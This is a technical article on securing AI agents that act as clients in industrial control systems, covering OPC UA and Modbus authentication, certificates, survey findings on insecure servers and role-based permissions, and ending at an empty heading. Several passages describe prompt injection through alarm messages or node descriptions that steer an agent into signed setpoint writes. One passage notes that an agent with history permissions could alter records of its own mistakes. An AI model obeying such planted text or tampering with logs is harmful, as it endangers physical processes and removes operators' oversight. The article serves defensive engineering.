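# Security, auditing and access control for AI agents acting as clients in industrial automation systems

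## Industrial control networks and AI agents as clients

Industrial automation systems are the instruments, computers and networks that run physical processes in refineries, waterworks, power stations and factories. For decades, the programs that sent commands to this equipment did only what engineers had programmed them to do. Researchers have now begun to connect AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the next action, through the same interfaces. An agent can read a temperature, respond to an alarm, change a target value or start a machine, and unless someone has arranged otherwise, the equipment handles its commands like those of any other client software. Whether this is safe depends on who the client is, what it may do, who can stop it and what record it leaves.

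### From the sensor to the operator's screen

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, as distinct from office IT. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, published by the US standards institute NIST in 2023, describes the control loop central to most OT. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target called the setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve or motor acts on the process.

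In an imaginary stirred-tank reactor, two liquids react in a vessel and give off heat. Cold water runs through a jacket around the vessel. A sensor measures the temperature of the contents, a valve sets the flow of water, and a controller adjusts the valve to hold the contents at 80 °C. If the reading climbs to 82 °C, the controller opens the valve further.

That controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats a short cycle of reading inputs, running the control program and writing outputs. Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2014), a manual for the company's S7-1500 controllers, gives an example in which the cycle lasts 7 to 12 milliseconds. By default, a cycle longer than 150 milliseconds triggers an error routine, and the controller stops if engineers haven't loaded one. Reaction takes somewhat longer than one cycle, because a signal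 that arrives just after the PLC has read its inputs must wait for the next cycle. For a program that takes 10 milliseconds, Siemens' *Interpretation of the measured variable "PN reaction time" via process image* puts the time from input to output at 12 to 26 milliseconds.

The program for the reactor would normally be a PID loop, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms that it adds up. If e is the measured temperature minus the setpoint, then

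valve opening = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

The valve therefore responds to the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants when they tune the loop. In daily work, an operator changes only the setpoint.

Operators monitor the process and enter new setpoints on a screen called a human-machine interface (HMI). For equipment spread over a wide area, such as pipelines or water networks, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings at a control centre and sends commands back. NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as example polling intervals. A distributed control system does similar work within one site, such as a refinery.

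Dangerous processes also have a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, which brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. For example, the reactor's screen might raise an alarm at 90 °C, and its safety system might shut off the feed at 95 °C, whatever the PLC is doing. According to NIST, safety systems are often fully independent of the main controls, though some newer designs let the two communicate.

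### The Purdue levels

The production systems above the control room are manufacturing execution systems, which schedule and track orders, and historians, which are databases of past readings. The business network sits above those. The usual way to describe these layers is the Purdue model. SANS's *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures* traces it to work at Purdue University in the early 1990s on how control systems and business networks should relate. The descriptions below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight partner agencies.

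| Level | What sits there | In the reactor plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Temperature sensor, cooling valve |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | The PLC that runs the temperature loop |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, HMIs | The operator's screen |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Manufacturing execution systems, historians | Batch schedule, temperature history |
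| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Business IT | Order management, email |

The levels also serve as a plan for firewalls. NIST advises sites to permit connections only between adjacent levels, so that a machine at level 4 has no direct path to levels 2, 1 or 0.

AI agents do not fit well into these levels. According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data that the plant has exported. An agent that changes setpoints has to reach level 1 or 2, but its model may run in a cloud data centre outside the plant. Either the model must run on a server inside the plant, or an intermediate program must carry its requests across the boundaries between levels.

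### Clients, servers and what a request can do

In much of the traffic between levels, a client sends a request to a server, which holds the data and functions and replies. A PLC can itself run a server, with the operator's screen as one of its clients. The harm a client can do depends heavily on the kind of request it sends.

Reading a value does not change the process, but a client that reads too much can slow the controller down. On the S7-1500, default settings let communication take up to half of the processor's time, which can double the length of the control cycle.

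Writing a setpoint changes the controller's target but leaves the control loop running. This gives some protection because the PLC still controls how far the valve opens, but a setpoint within the permitted range can still be a bad one. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a temperature target that the plant cannot reach because the cooling is already at its limit.

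Calling a method runs a function on the server, such as a cleaning sequence. One call may set off many movements, but the client has access only to the method's name, arguments and result. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026), agents control a simulated factory in which every machine skill is a method, from moving a plate along a conveyor to inserting a block.

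Whether a client starts an action by writing a variable or calling a method depends on how an engineer built the server. Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, connected a language model to a spray-coating machine that has a single text variable for all its actions. When a client writes "Apply Coating" into that variable, the robot starts. Any client with permission to write that variable can therefore run the whole process.

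Changing the control logic has the deepest effect because it replaces the program that the PLC runs. A new program could alter the constants of the reactor's loop or close the valve when the vessel gets hot. Many PLCs have a physical key switch to prevent such changes, and NIST recommends that sites leave it at "Run" unless someone is programming the device.

### OPC UA, Modbus and MQTT

OPC UA is a vendor-neutral standard (IEC 62541) for exchanging data and commands between controllers, operator screens, production systems and business software. An OPC UA server presents its contents as a network of nodes, each a variable, object, method or type definition. In an example from the OPC Foundation, which publishes the standard, a temperature transmitter appears as one object with a value, alarm parameters and alarm limits. After opening a session (a logged-in connection), a client can browse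 the nodes, read and write them, call methods, or subscribe to notifications of changes. The standard includes authentication and encryption. Many clients can also work out data formats at run time, which makes OPC UA well suited to an agent with no prior knowledge of the plant.

Modbus, from 1979, is much older and simpler. It remains common on meters, motor drives and small controllers. A Modbus client reads or writes numbered registers, each holding a number with no name or unit. The reactor's setpoint might appear as 800 in register 12, and only the device's documentation would show that this means 80.0 °C. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with access to PLCs, points out that the same pump command can be a named symbol on one controller and a numbered register on another. An agent using Modbus therefore depends on somebody having written a table of what the registers mean.

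In MQTT, a sender publishes a message under a topic and a broker delivers it to every subscriber, so senders and receivers do not need each other's addresses. Plants use it to send readings to many recipients, including cloud services. Client-server OPC UA suits that job less well. *A Kafka-Centric Communication Fabric for Near-Real-Time, Cloud-Replicated Closed-Loop Manufacturing Process Control* (2026) cites studies in which a single server slowed down as the number of simultaneous clients grew. OPC UA also has a publish-subscribe mode that can run over MQTT. Köhle and colleagues used OPC UA for commands to the machines and MQTT for messages among the agents.

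### The agent's loop

An engineer fixes a conventional client's behaviour before it runs, deciding which values the reactor's screen reads, how often it reads them, and which variable changes when the operator presses a button. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) calls this kind of system an automaton, meaning that it follows predefined logic and fixed relationships. This regularity also helps defenders. NIST describes OT traffic as more repeatable and predictable than IT traffic, and suggests that monitoring tools use this to detect anomalies.

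An agent client starts from a goal stated in words. The program around the model, often called the runner, sends the model the goal, standing instructions and a list of tools, such as "read a variable" or "write a variable". The model returns a tool call, a piece of text that names a tool and its arguments. The runner executes the call, usually through bridge software that turns it into an OPC UA or Modbus request, and adds the result to the model's input. The model then uses the longer input to produce the next call. The loop ends when the model returns an ordinary answer instead of a tool call or reaches a limit. Because the model has no connection to the plant, a check between the tool call and the network can still block a bad command.

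Because the model chooses each step afresh, the same job can produce different traffic. Köhle and colleagues gave a single agent the same simple production order ten times. The order needs 18 tool calls, and the agent filled it every time, using between 18 and 24. Some of this variation is deliberate, because developers usually build randomness into a model's output, and Köhle and colleagues kept some so that the agent would try different ways out of a fault. A monitor that expects fixed sequences will raise false alarms about such a client.

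The reactor's screen only displays alarm messages, but an agent's model processes them as input. In the agent design that Xia describes, the program merges the instructions and the current data into one input text for the model to reason over, so an alarm message or a variable's description reaches the model by the same route as the operator's order. Vyas and colleagues warn that prompt injection becomes a credible threat once a model reads plant text, because someone who can alter that text can insert words that the model treats as an instruction.

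On one task in the simulated factory, the single agent made 21 calls in an average of 48 seconds, or about one every 2.3 seconds. A person would struggle to approve each call at that rate, but a PLC with a 10-millisecond cycle completes about 230 cycles between calls. Most of the delay probably comes from the model. *What is model context protocol?*, in the trade magazine Control Design, gives an estimate, not a measurement, of only 10 to 100 milliseconds for the delay added by the bridge software.

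Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, treat the model as a slow supervisor above a fast controller. The fast loop runs at millisecond rates, and the model revises its targets every few seconds or minutes. The last value stays in force between revisions and if a call to the model fails. Each new value is based on data as old as the model's response time. If the reactor were heating by half a degree per second and the model took 10 seconds to answer, the reading it used would be 5 degrees too low. Vyas and colleagues consider delays of tens of seconds tolerable for batch work and slow supervision, but rule out language models where the process needs a reaction within milliseconds. An agent can therefore reasonably take over some of the operator's work with setpoints, while the PLC keeps control of the valve.

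### "Lower the reactor temperature by 5 degrees"

If the operator types that sentence to an agent like the one Hofmann and colleagues built, the runner adds it to a standing prompt that lists the plant's variables with their identifiers and data types, the server's address and any credentials. The model must first work out what the operator means. Nobody can write to a measurement, so "temperature" has to mean the setpoint. But if the setpoint is 80 °C and the reading is 81 °C, the operator might want a new setpoint of 75 or 76 °C. This ambiguity doesn't arise at the screen, because the operator enters the new setpoint directly.

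The model selects the setpoint variable and calls a tool to adjust it by −5. Hofmann and colleagues provided a separate "adjust" tool so that ordinary code, not the model, does the arithmetic. The tool opens an OPC UA session with the PLC's server, reads 80, subtracts 5 and writes 75. The server accepts the value, and the control program picks it up in one of its next cycles. The error e jumps from 0 to 5, and the PLC sends the valve a command to open further. The valve takes perhaps a few seconds to move, and the vessel some minutes to cool. Long before the vessel has cooled, the tool has reported success and the model has told the operator that the job is done.

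A small error near the top of this chain passes through the remaining steps uncorrected. If the model drops the minus sign, the setpoint becomes 85 °C, the PLC closes the valve and the reaction heats the vessel. If the model issues the call twice, the setpoint falls to 70 °C. In trials by Hofmann and colleagues, models made both kinds of mistake with a motor's speed. The server accepts 85 because the session is valid and the number is plausible, and the alarm at 90 °C does not sound.

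The report of success also confirms only that the server stored a number. If the cooling valve was already fully open, the temperature will not fall. An agent that checks its work by reading back the setpoint will find 75 and miss the problem. It would have to read the temperature several minutes later to detect it.

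## How industrial protocols authenticate and encrypt a connection

The server in the reactor plant accepted a setpoint of 85 °C because the session was valid. The requirements for getting a valid session vary widely by protocol. Plain Modbus has no login, so any program that can reach the PLC over the network can write its registers. OPC UA has a login procedure that identifies the client program and the user separately, though an engineer can switch much of it off.

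The procedure relies on key pairs, each made up of a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner shares. Anyone with the public key can check signatures made with the private key and encrypt messages that only the owner can decrypt. A certificate is a file that ties a public key to a name. Either a certificate authority signs it to vouch for the owner, or the owner signs it with their own private key, in which case it is self-signed.

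### Opening an OPC UA connection

To write the reactor's setpoint, an agent's bridge software first sends the server a GetEndpoints request. The reply contains the server's certificate and a list of endpoints, each with a security mode, a security policy and the types of user credential that the server accepts there. Nothing protects this exchange, so another machine could have sent the reply, or removed the secure endpoints from it so that the client uses a weak one. The client can detect the removal later. According to Part 2 of the OPC Foundation's OPC UA specification, which covers security, the client checks the server's list again once the connection is secure and disconnects if the list has changed.

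The client and server next check each other's certificates against their own trust lists, which an administrator fills with the certificates of approved applications or of a certificate authority. Each installation of an OPC UA program has its own certificate, so the same bridge software on two computers counts as two applications. Passing the check means that an administrator has approved the certificate, directly or through the authority. It does not show that the sender owns the certificate, because certificates are public and anyone can copy one.

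Ownership comes out when the client opens the secure channel. With the older RSA method, the client makes up a random secret, encrypts it with the server's public key and signs the message with its own private key. The server decrypts the secret, checks the signature and returns a secret of its own. Both sides then compute the same set of working keys:

working keys = KDF(client's secret, server's secret)

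KDF stands for key derivation function, a fixed calculation that turns the two secrets into keys. An impostor with a copied server certificate fails at this point because it can't decrypt the client's secret, and one with a copied client certificate can't produce the signature. Opening the channel therefore proves that each application holds the private key for its certificate. The two sides use the working keys for all later messages. According to the OPC Foundation, they typically replace these keys at least every two hours.

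A newer method uses elliptic curves. Each side creates a temporary key pair for the connection, and both derive the working keys from these pairs. Someone who records the traffic and later steals the permanent private keys still can't decrypt it, whereas with the RSA method they could.

So far the server has identified a program. The user comes in with the session. The client sends a CreateSession request, the server answers with a random number, and the client sends ActivateSession with one of four kinds of credential:

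- An anonymous login proves nothing about the user.
- A username and password prove that the client has the password. The client encrypts the password before sending it.
- For a user certificate, the client signs the server's random number, which proves that it holds the private key at that moment.
- An issued token is a short text signed by an identity provider, the server on which a company manages its user accounts. It proves that the provider vouched for the holder and that the token has not expired.

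The Industrial Ethernet Security Harmonization Group, made up of four standards bodies including the OPC Foundation, compares tokens with passwords in its *Whitepaper on Human User Authentication in the OT Environment* (2025). Passwords usually stay valid for months or years, and tokens for minutes, hours or days. A token can name the one device that may accept it and list the holder's roles (see the next section). The device checks the token with the provider's public key, so tokens work on a network with no link to the provider. The device also needs an accurate clock to tell whether a token has expired, and some field devices cannot keep accurate time.

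A token's short lifetime matters more for an agent client than for a person, because the agent's standing prompt can include the server's credentials, as in a design like that of Hofmann and colleagues. A password leaked from the prompt may work for another year, while a token that expires in an hour and works on only one PLC gives a thief much less access.

Once the session is active, the server knows which application and which user it is dealing with. OPC UA over HTTPS is an exception. The channel does not authenticate the application there, so the server has to rely on the user credential. A client can change the user of a running session by sending ActivateSession again. If the channel breaks, the session stays valid for a while so that the client can return to it over a new channel.

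### Modes, policies and certificate upkeep

OPC UA has three security modes. In Sign mode, the sender attaches a short code that it computes from the message and a working key, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check the code. Someone on the network can read a new setpoint of 75 but can't change it to 85 without the receiver noticing. Sign and Encrypt mode also hides the content. None mode neither signs nor encrypts messages, and the OPC Foundation requires products to switch it off by default if they offer a more secure option.

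The security policy names the algorithms and key lengths behind the mode. *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2020) lists the six policies of that year. One was None, and three were still sound. The other two, Basic128Rsa15 and Basic256, had been obsolete since 2017 because they rely on SHA-1, a method of computing checksums that is no longer safe for signatures. A PLC may run for decades, so its owner has to expect at least one policy to become obsolete during its life.

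Erba, Müller and Tippenhauer (2021) point out in *Security Analysis of Vendor Implementations of the OPC UA Protocol* that the security mode and the user credential are separate choices. A server can require a password but exchange unsigned messages, or encrypt all messages but accept anonymous users, so encryption alone does not determine who may connect.

Much of the work is managing certificates. In a plant with 20 OPC UA servers and self-signed certificates, an administrator who adds an agent client must put its certificate on 20 trust lists and put 20 server certificates on the client's list. Removing the agent means deleting its certificate from all 20 servers' lists. With a certificate authority, every program trusts the authority instead, and adding a client requires one new certificate. Removing a client means adding its certificate to the authority's revocation list, which names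 certificates that are no longer valid, but this has no effect on a server until it receives the updated list. A Global Discovery Server, a central OPC UA service, can distribute certificates and lists automatically.

Erba and colleagues found some mention of this service for four of 22 commercial products and an implementation in one of 16 programming libraries.

### Which function counters which threat

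In Part 2 the OPC Foundation lists the attacks it expects and the functions that counter them. The table groups them by function.

| Function | Threats it counters |
|---|---|
| Certificates and trust lists | Rogue servers, rogue discovery servers |
| Signatures on messages | Forged messages, altered messages, rogue publishers, a sender's later denial |
| Timestamps, sequence numbers and session numbers | Replay of recorded messages, suppression of messages |
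| Tie between session and secure channel | Takeover of a running session |
| Encryption | Eavesdropping, theft of credentials on the network |
| Second look at the endpoint list | Downgrade to a weaker connection |
| Little work and little information before login | Flooding, profiling of the server |
| Limits on channels and sessions | Exhaustion of the server's resources |
| Checks on message format and parameter ranges | Malformed messages |
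| Certification tests | Crashes |

The OPC Foundation considers Sign sufficient against every threat except eavesdropping and server profiling, which call for Sign and Encrypt. For a reactor's temperature setpoint, signing matters more than encryption, because someone who can alter the setpoint can overheat the vessel, while a competitor who reads the temperature learns something about the recipe.

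The functions protect much less against a client that has logged in properly. The OPC Foundation gives the example of a server with room for ten sessions, where one legitimate client opens all ten and locks everyone else out. Bridge software could do this by accident if it opened a new session for every tool call and failed to close it. At one call every 2.3 seconds, the rate in the factory experiment, it would use up all ten sessions in less than half a minute. Authentication helps the plant identify the client responsible.

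In OPC UA's publish-subscribe mode, publishers and subscribers in a group share the same keys, so every member can send as well as receive. The OPC Foundation describes a controller that publishes to three operator screens. An attacker who takes over one screen can publish false values, which the other two can't distinguish from the controller's. A plant that gives an agent a group's keys to receive readings also gives it the means to publish them. One remedy is to set up a separate group for each subscriber.

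### How other protocols compare

FieldComm Group, ODVA, OPC Foundation and PROFIBUS & PROFINET International maintain many of the protocols that plants use, and reviewed ten of them in *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols* (2026). The protocols that don't run on Ethernet, such as HART, IO-Link and PROFIBUS, have no authentication, integrity protection or encryption. The four that do (OPC UA, EtherNet/IP, PROFINET and HART-IP) now have security functions in their specifications, though products may not implement them.

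Several of the secure versions below use TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages. CIP Security is the secure version of EtherNet/IP. The review does not cover Modbus or DNP3. DNP3 is common in North American power and water networks.

| Protocol | Who is authenticated | What is signed or encrypted | What is optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPC UA | Both applications, by certificate; the user, by credential | Sign covers integrity; Sign and Encrypt adds secrecy | The mode; the user credential |
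| Modbus/TCP | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing to configure |
| Modbus Security | Client and server, by certificate | TLS signs and normally encrypts all messages | Its use in place of plain Modbus |
| DNP3 Secure Authentication | Control centre and field device, by shared key | Signatures on critical requests such as control commands; no encryption of them | Signatures on other requests; TLS in addition |
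| CIP Security | Both devices, by certificate or shared key | TLS signs messages | Encryption; authentication of the user |
| PROFINET security | Controller and device, by certificate | Signatures in class 2; encryption of process data as well in class 3 | The class |
| MQTT with TLS | The broker, by certificate; the sender, by password or certificate | TLS signs and encrypts the link to the broker | TLS itself; authentication of the sender |

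With MQTT, TLS protects only the link between each program and the broker. A machine that takes commands from a topic receives them from the broker and has no proof of who published them, so the plant has to rely on the broker's rules about who may publish to that topic.

*Missed Opportunities* (Dahlmanns, Lohmöller et al., 2022) dates the TLS specifications to 2014 for DNP3, 2015 for EtherNet/IP and 2018 for Modbus. CISA's statement that secure versions of industrial protocols have been available for over two decades therefore overstates the age of some of them. A Modbus pump controller from 2015 predates the secure version of its protocol and is only about halfway through a normal service life.

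### What researchers found in practice

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security analysed the OPC UA standard in 2017 and found no systematic errors. OPC UA installations were much less secure than the standard itself.

From February to August 2020, Dahlmanns and colleagues scanned all IPv4 addresses every week for OPC UA servers on the standard port. They read each server's advertised settings, tried to open a channel with a self-signed certificate and, where the server allowed anonymous users, looked through its nodes. They wrote no values and called no methods. The last scan found 1,114 servers, excluding discovery servers, which only point to other servers.

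Of these servers, 270 (24%) offered only mode None. Another 280 (25%) supported nothing stronger than the obsolete SHA-1 policies, and only 16 required a sound policy. Anonymous users could access 493 servers (44%), at least 295 of which appeared to be production systems. On a third of the open servers, an anonymous client could write to more than a tenth of the nodes, which had names such as "rSetFillLevel". None of the methods had names suggesting that they would move a machine directly. Seventy-one servers enforced secure communication but still allowed anonymous access.

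Researchers found the same certificate on 385 devices in 24 networks. Anyone who extracted its private key from one device could probably have impersonated the others. The manufacturer blamed distributors and operators for ignoring the manual. It warned its customers in June, but the researchers saw no change three months later.

Altogether, 92% of the servers had at least one such deficit, and the share stayed between 91% and 94% over the seven months. These servers had been left open to the internet, and their owners may well be less careful than most. The figure should not be applied to servers behind a plant's firewall, which such a scan cannot reach.

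Part of the blame lies with the products. Erba and colleagues studied 22 commercial products, using only the manuals, and 16 libraries, which they ran and tested. Counting a library's client and server parts separately, they arrived at 48 items:

| Result | Items |
|---|---|
| No security functions | 7 |
| Signing and encryption, but no working trust list or no instructions for one | 11 |
| Trust list switched off by default | 8 |
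| Instructions that have users exchange certificates over an unprotected connection | 12 |
| Correct | 10 |

With the 12, the user connects first and then approves whatever certificate has arrived, which may be an attacker's. The standard permits this on the assumption that trained staff do the approving. The user could compare the certificate's fingerprint with a copy obtained some other way, but probably rarely does so during a busy commissioning week.

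The results for client software matter most for agents, which connect as clients. All 12 client libraries with security functions were vulnerable to a rogue server because they lacked a working trust list, came with it switched off or had unsafe instructions. Bridge software that uses such a library with its default settings will set up an encrypted connection with whichever machine answers. If the reactor's agent connects to an impostor that falsely reports 70 °C, the agent may raise the setpoint of a reactor that is already too hot. Some of these libraries have probably improved since 2021, and Honeywell added security to its product after a draft of the study appeared.

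The 92% figure is from 2020 and may not describe OPC UA settings today, because later measurements cover other things. In scans from 2021, Dahlmanns and colleagues looked for TLS on ten protocols and found it on 6.5% of 967,551 hosts, many of which ran MQTT or similar protocols that are also common outside industry. None of the 30,083 Modbus hosts used the secure version. About 42% of the hosts with TLS had a fault such as an outdated version or missing access control. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, used the device search engine Shodan to count 68,243 OT devices on the internet. Their count measures exposure, not OPC UA settings, and includes some decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

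The basic problem appears to persist, though. *An Experimental Study of Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection for OPC UA* (2026) still describes plants that may run OPC UA unencrypted for speed or compatibility, but gives no count of them. In *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, Greig (2026) reported that after attacks on hundreds of US water systems in at least 12 states, many of the affected devices were found to have default passwords or none.

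### Why plants leave the security off

In February 2026, CISA published *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate*, based on interviews with plant owners and operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* (2026) describes the report in detail. What operators believe prevents them from securing their communication may differ from what they would find if they tried, but their beliefs matter because they decide what gets installed.

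Cost is the first obstacle to secure communication. Upgrading a component to support it can cost as much as the component did, and sometimes there is also a licence fee. Operators found the costs of firewalls and monitoring tools easier to predict and justify.

Most of the operators found certificates hard to deploy and maintain and needed outside help. Often no one takes clear responsibility for the certificates on field devices, because operators manage the devices and the security team manages the certificates. Operators also feared that an expired certificate would cause a device to drop a safety message. Some considered ignoring expiry dates at first and enforcing them later.

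Operators also doubted that older devices could compute signatures fast enough. The IEC 61850 standard for power systems allows no more than 3 milliseconds from end to end for certain protection messages. They also worried that encryption would use too much bandwidth and prevent monitoring tools from reading the traffic. CISA found that many operators had confused signing with encryption and assumed that secure communication means encrypting everything. It advises operators to sign OT traffic broadly, encrypt sensitive content such as passwords and key exchanges, and begin with remote access and firmware uploads.

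Most of these objections are weaker for an agent's connection. A signature that takes milliseconds won't noticeably slow a model that takes seconds to choose a setpoint. Monitoring tools can still read commands that are signed but not encrypted. If the agent's certificate expires, the server refuses the connection and the PLC keeps the last setpoint, which is inconvenient but rarely dangerous. The plant also has to secure only one new client, rather than every device it owns. Cost is still an objection where the PLC is too old to support a secure protocol. Help Net Security reports that some owners in this situation "wrap" the traffic with a gateway, but the traffic between the gateway and the PLC remains unprotected.

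The four standards bodies are more permissive than CISA. In their April 2026 paper, they recommend using the built-in security of Ethernet protocols "based on the risk assessment", and they allow owners to disable parts of it to accommodate older devices if the surroundings provide enough protection. In one of their examples, a PLC, a gateway and five devices use no protocol security because they are behind locked doors on a network with no outside connection. They reason that an attacker who can't reach the network can't forge messages on it.

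That reasoning is sound for the example but fails once the plant connects an agent. If the model runs in the cloud, the network is no longer isolated. Even if the model runs on a server inside the plant, emails or documents that the agent processes may contain instructions from outside. The paper also describes the intended users as trained professionals who always follow internal guidelines. That is optimistic about people, and no one can guarantee that a language model will behave that way. An owner who left signatures off because of such an assessment should repeat the assessment before adding an agent.

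### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose the reactor's server accepts only Sign and Encrypt connections, its trust lists are correct, and the agent logs in with a token that expires in an hour. If the model drops the minus sign from a setpoint of −85 °C, the bridge software sends 85 °C. The signature, certificate, token and sequence number are all valid, so the server writes the wrong setpoint.

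The OPC Foundation says that a signature indicates a message came from the owner of the private key. When the client is an AI agent, the bridge software usually holds that key and signs whatever the model's tool call contains. If somebody plants an instruction in an alarm message and the model obeys it, the resulting command is signed with the same key as one the operator asked for. The OPC Foundation describes a similar problem with stolen passwords, where everything the thief does could appear legitimate, but prompt injection doesn't require the attacker to steal anything.

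Replay protection has the same limit. It stops an outsider from recording a message and resending it, but if the model issues "lower by 5 degrees" twice, the bridge software sends two writes, each with a fresh sequence number, and the server accepts both.

The signature is also limited as evidence of who sent a message. After the channel opens, the client and server sign messages with working keys that both of them hold. The server can attribute a message to the client because only the two of them hold the keys and the server did not write the message itself. An investigator who has only the server's records can't rule out that the server computed the signature, and would also need the client's records to establish who sent the value 85. No step of the handshake compares that value with the state of the process, so the plant needs a separate check to keep it out of the reactor.

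## Roles and permissions on the server

After a client logs in, an OPC UA server can still refuse individual requests based on the roles it has granted to the session. A role is a named set of permissions. A plant can use roles to let an agent read the reactor's temperature but not write the setpoint, or write that setpoint and nothing else. Roles can't stop an agent that is allowed to write the setpoint from writing 85 instead of 75, because permissions don't depend on the value being written.

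### How a session gets its roles

Each role has a list of users and may also have a list of applications and a list of endpoints. Under the OPC Foundation's *4 Role Model*, the core of Part 18 of the specification, the session has to satisfy every list that an administrator has set up:

role granted = user matches AND application matches AND endpoint matches

A user entry can be a username, the fingerprint of a user certificate, or a group or role named in a token. An application entry is the identifier in the client program's certificate, and it applies only on a signed channel. An endpoint entry specifies the server address the client used and can require a particular security mode.

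The OPC Foundation's *4.9 Roles*, from Part 3, gives an example with an operator named Joe. If Joe logs in through the program on operator station 1, his session gets a role that can write a setpoint. If he uses a generic OPC UA program instead, it gets only the basic role for authenticated users, which can see that the setpoint exists but can't read its value. If an operator pastes a password into an agent's prompt, the same rule keeps the agent's bridge software from getting the operator role, as long as that role lists only the operator stations' programs.

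A role's application list can name either the programs that qualify for the role or the programs that don't. A new role starts with an empty list of excluded programs, so every program qualifies until someone fills in the list. If the list of users is empty, however, the server grants the role to nobody.

The server assigns three roles automatically: Anonymous to every session, AuthenticatedUser to every session with user credentials, and TrustedApplication to every session with a trusted certificate and a signed channel. A session gets the combined permissions of all its roles. No role can take a permission away, so if an engineer lets Anonymous write a variable, every client can write it.

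Administrators can change roles while the plant is running. The server must then reassess open sessions, so an administrator can take away an agent's write permission without waiting for it to log in again.

### The standard roles

The OPC Foundation suggests permissions for the three automatic roles and for six others:

| Role | Suggested permissions |
|---|---|
| Observer | Browse; read live and historical data; subscribe to data and events |
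| Operator | As Observer; also write some live data and call some methods |
| Engineer | Browse; read and write configuration data; read history; subscribe; call methods |
| Supervisor | As Observer; also call methods |
| ConfigureAdmin | Change settings unrelated to security |
| SecurityAdmin | Change security settings |

A more senior role doesn't always include the permissions of a junior one. For example, a supervisor can call methods but, unlike an operator, can't write live data. OPC Labs' *OPC UA Well-Known Roles* criticises the suggestions as imprecise, partly because they don't define "live data" or "configuration data". The reactor's setpoint could count as either. An engineer who gives an agent one of these roles therefore still has to decide what the role means on each server.

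### Permissions on a node

The OPC Foundation's *8.55 PermissionType* defines 17 permissions. Browse lets a client see a node and read its name, description and other attributes, except its value and its list of permissions. Read and Write apply to a variable's value. To call a method, a client needs the Call permission on both the method and its object. To receive an event, it needs ReceiveEvents on both the event type and the event's source.

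An agent that controls a temperature doesn't need the WriteAttribute, ModifyHistory or DeleteHistory permissions, which are easy to overlook. WriteAttribute can let a client change a node's description, which another agent might later read. ModifyHistory and DeleteHistory let a client alter or remove stored readings, so an agent with either permission could damage the evidence of its own mistakes.

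According to the OPC Foundation's *5.2.9 RolePermissions*, a server can have default permissions for a whole namespace (a group of nodes under one naming authority) and separate lists for individual nodes, so engineers don't have to set permissions on every node. A node's own list replaces the default. An engineer who adds a list to the setpoint for the agent must therefore repeat the operator's permissions in it, or the operator will lose access.

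Access restrictions check the client's connection, separately from its role. The OPC Foundation's *8.56 AccessRestrictionType* lets an engineer require a signed channel, an encrypted channel or a session for a given node. If the reactor's setpoint requires signing, a client on an unsigned channel can't write it, whatever its role. Signing and encryption requirements don't apply to browsing unless the engineer sets another flag.

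### Three agents at the reactor

Suppose the plant connects three agents, each with its own user account and role. The observer agent reports on the process. The advisory agent studies past batches and writes suggested setpoints to an extra variable, "proposed setpoint", which the operator's screen displays and the PLC ignores. The setpoint agent may change one target.

| Node | Observer agent | Advisory agent | Setpoint agent |
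|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Browse, Read | Browse, Read, ReadHistory | Browse, Read |
| Temperature setpoint | Browse, Read | Browse, Read, ReadHistory | Browse, Read, Write |
| Proposed setpoint | None | Browse, Read, Write | None |
| Alarm limit (90 °C) | Browse, Read | Browse, Read | Browse, Read |
| Controller constants | None | Browse, Read | None |
| Cleaning method | None | Browse | None |

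The entries marked "None" need extra configuration because all three sessions also automatically receive the AuthenticatedUser role and, on a signed channel, the TrustedApplication role. The OPC Foundation suggests letting both roles browse and read every node unrelated to security. To hide the controller constants from the observer agent, an engineer has to leave both roles out of that node's permissions.

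If the observer agent tries to write 75 to the setpoint, the server combines the permissions of the agent's roles, finds Browse and Read but no Write, and returns the error Bad_UserAccessDenied. The setpoint stays at 80 °C. The bridge software passes the error to the model, which may try again, but the server will refuse each time, whether the model misunderstood the operator or followed an instruction that someone planted in an alarm message.

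If the advisory agent calls the cleaning method, it gets the same error. Even if an engineer later grants it the Call permission on the reactor object and on a harmless method there, it can't start the cleaning, because it lacks that permission on the cleaning method itself.

The setpoint agent can't raise the alarm limit to 100 °C to silence an alarm, but it can write a setpoint of 75 °C or 85 °C.

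A client can look up its permissions rather than find them by trial and error. Each variable has a UserAccessLevel attribute that shows whether the current user may read or write it, and each method has a UserExecutable attribute that shows whether the user may call it. Bridge software could check these attributes after login and withhold tools whose calls the server would reject.

Part 2 of the OPC Foundation's specification recommends giving users access only to what their function requires. A plant can follow this advice more closely if the server divides the machine's functions into separate variables and methods. Hofmann and colleagues' spray-coating machine uses a single text variable to start every action, so permissions cannot allow a client to start one action and forbid the others. An engineer would first have to give each action its own method.

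### What permissions cannot express

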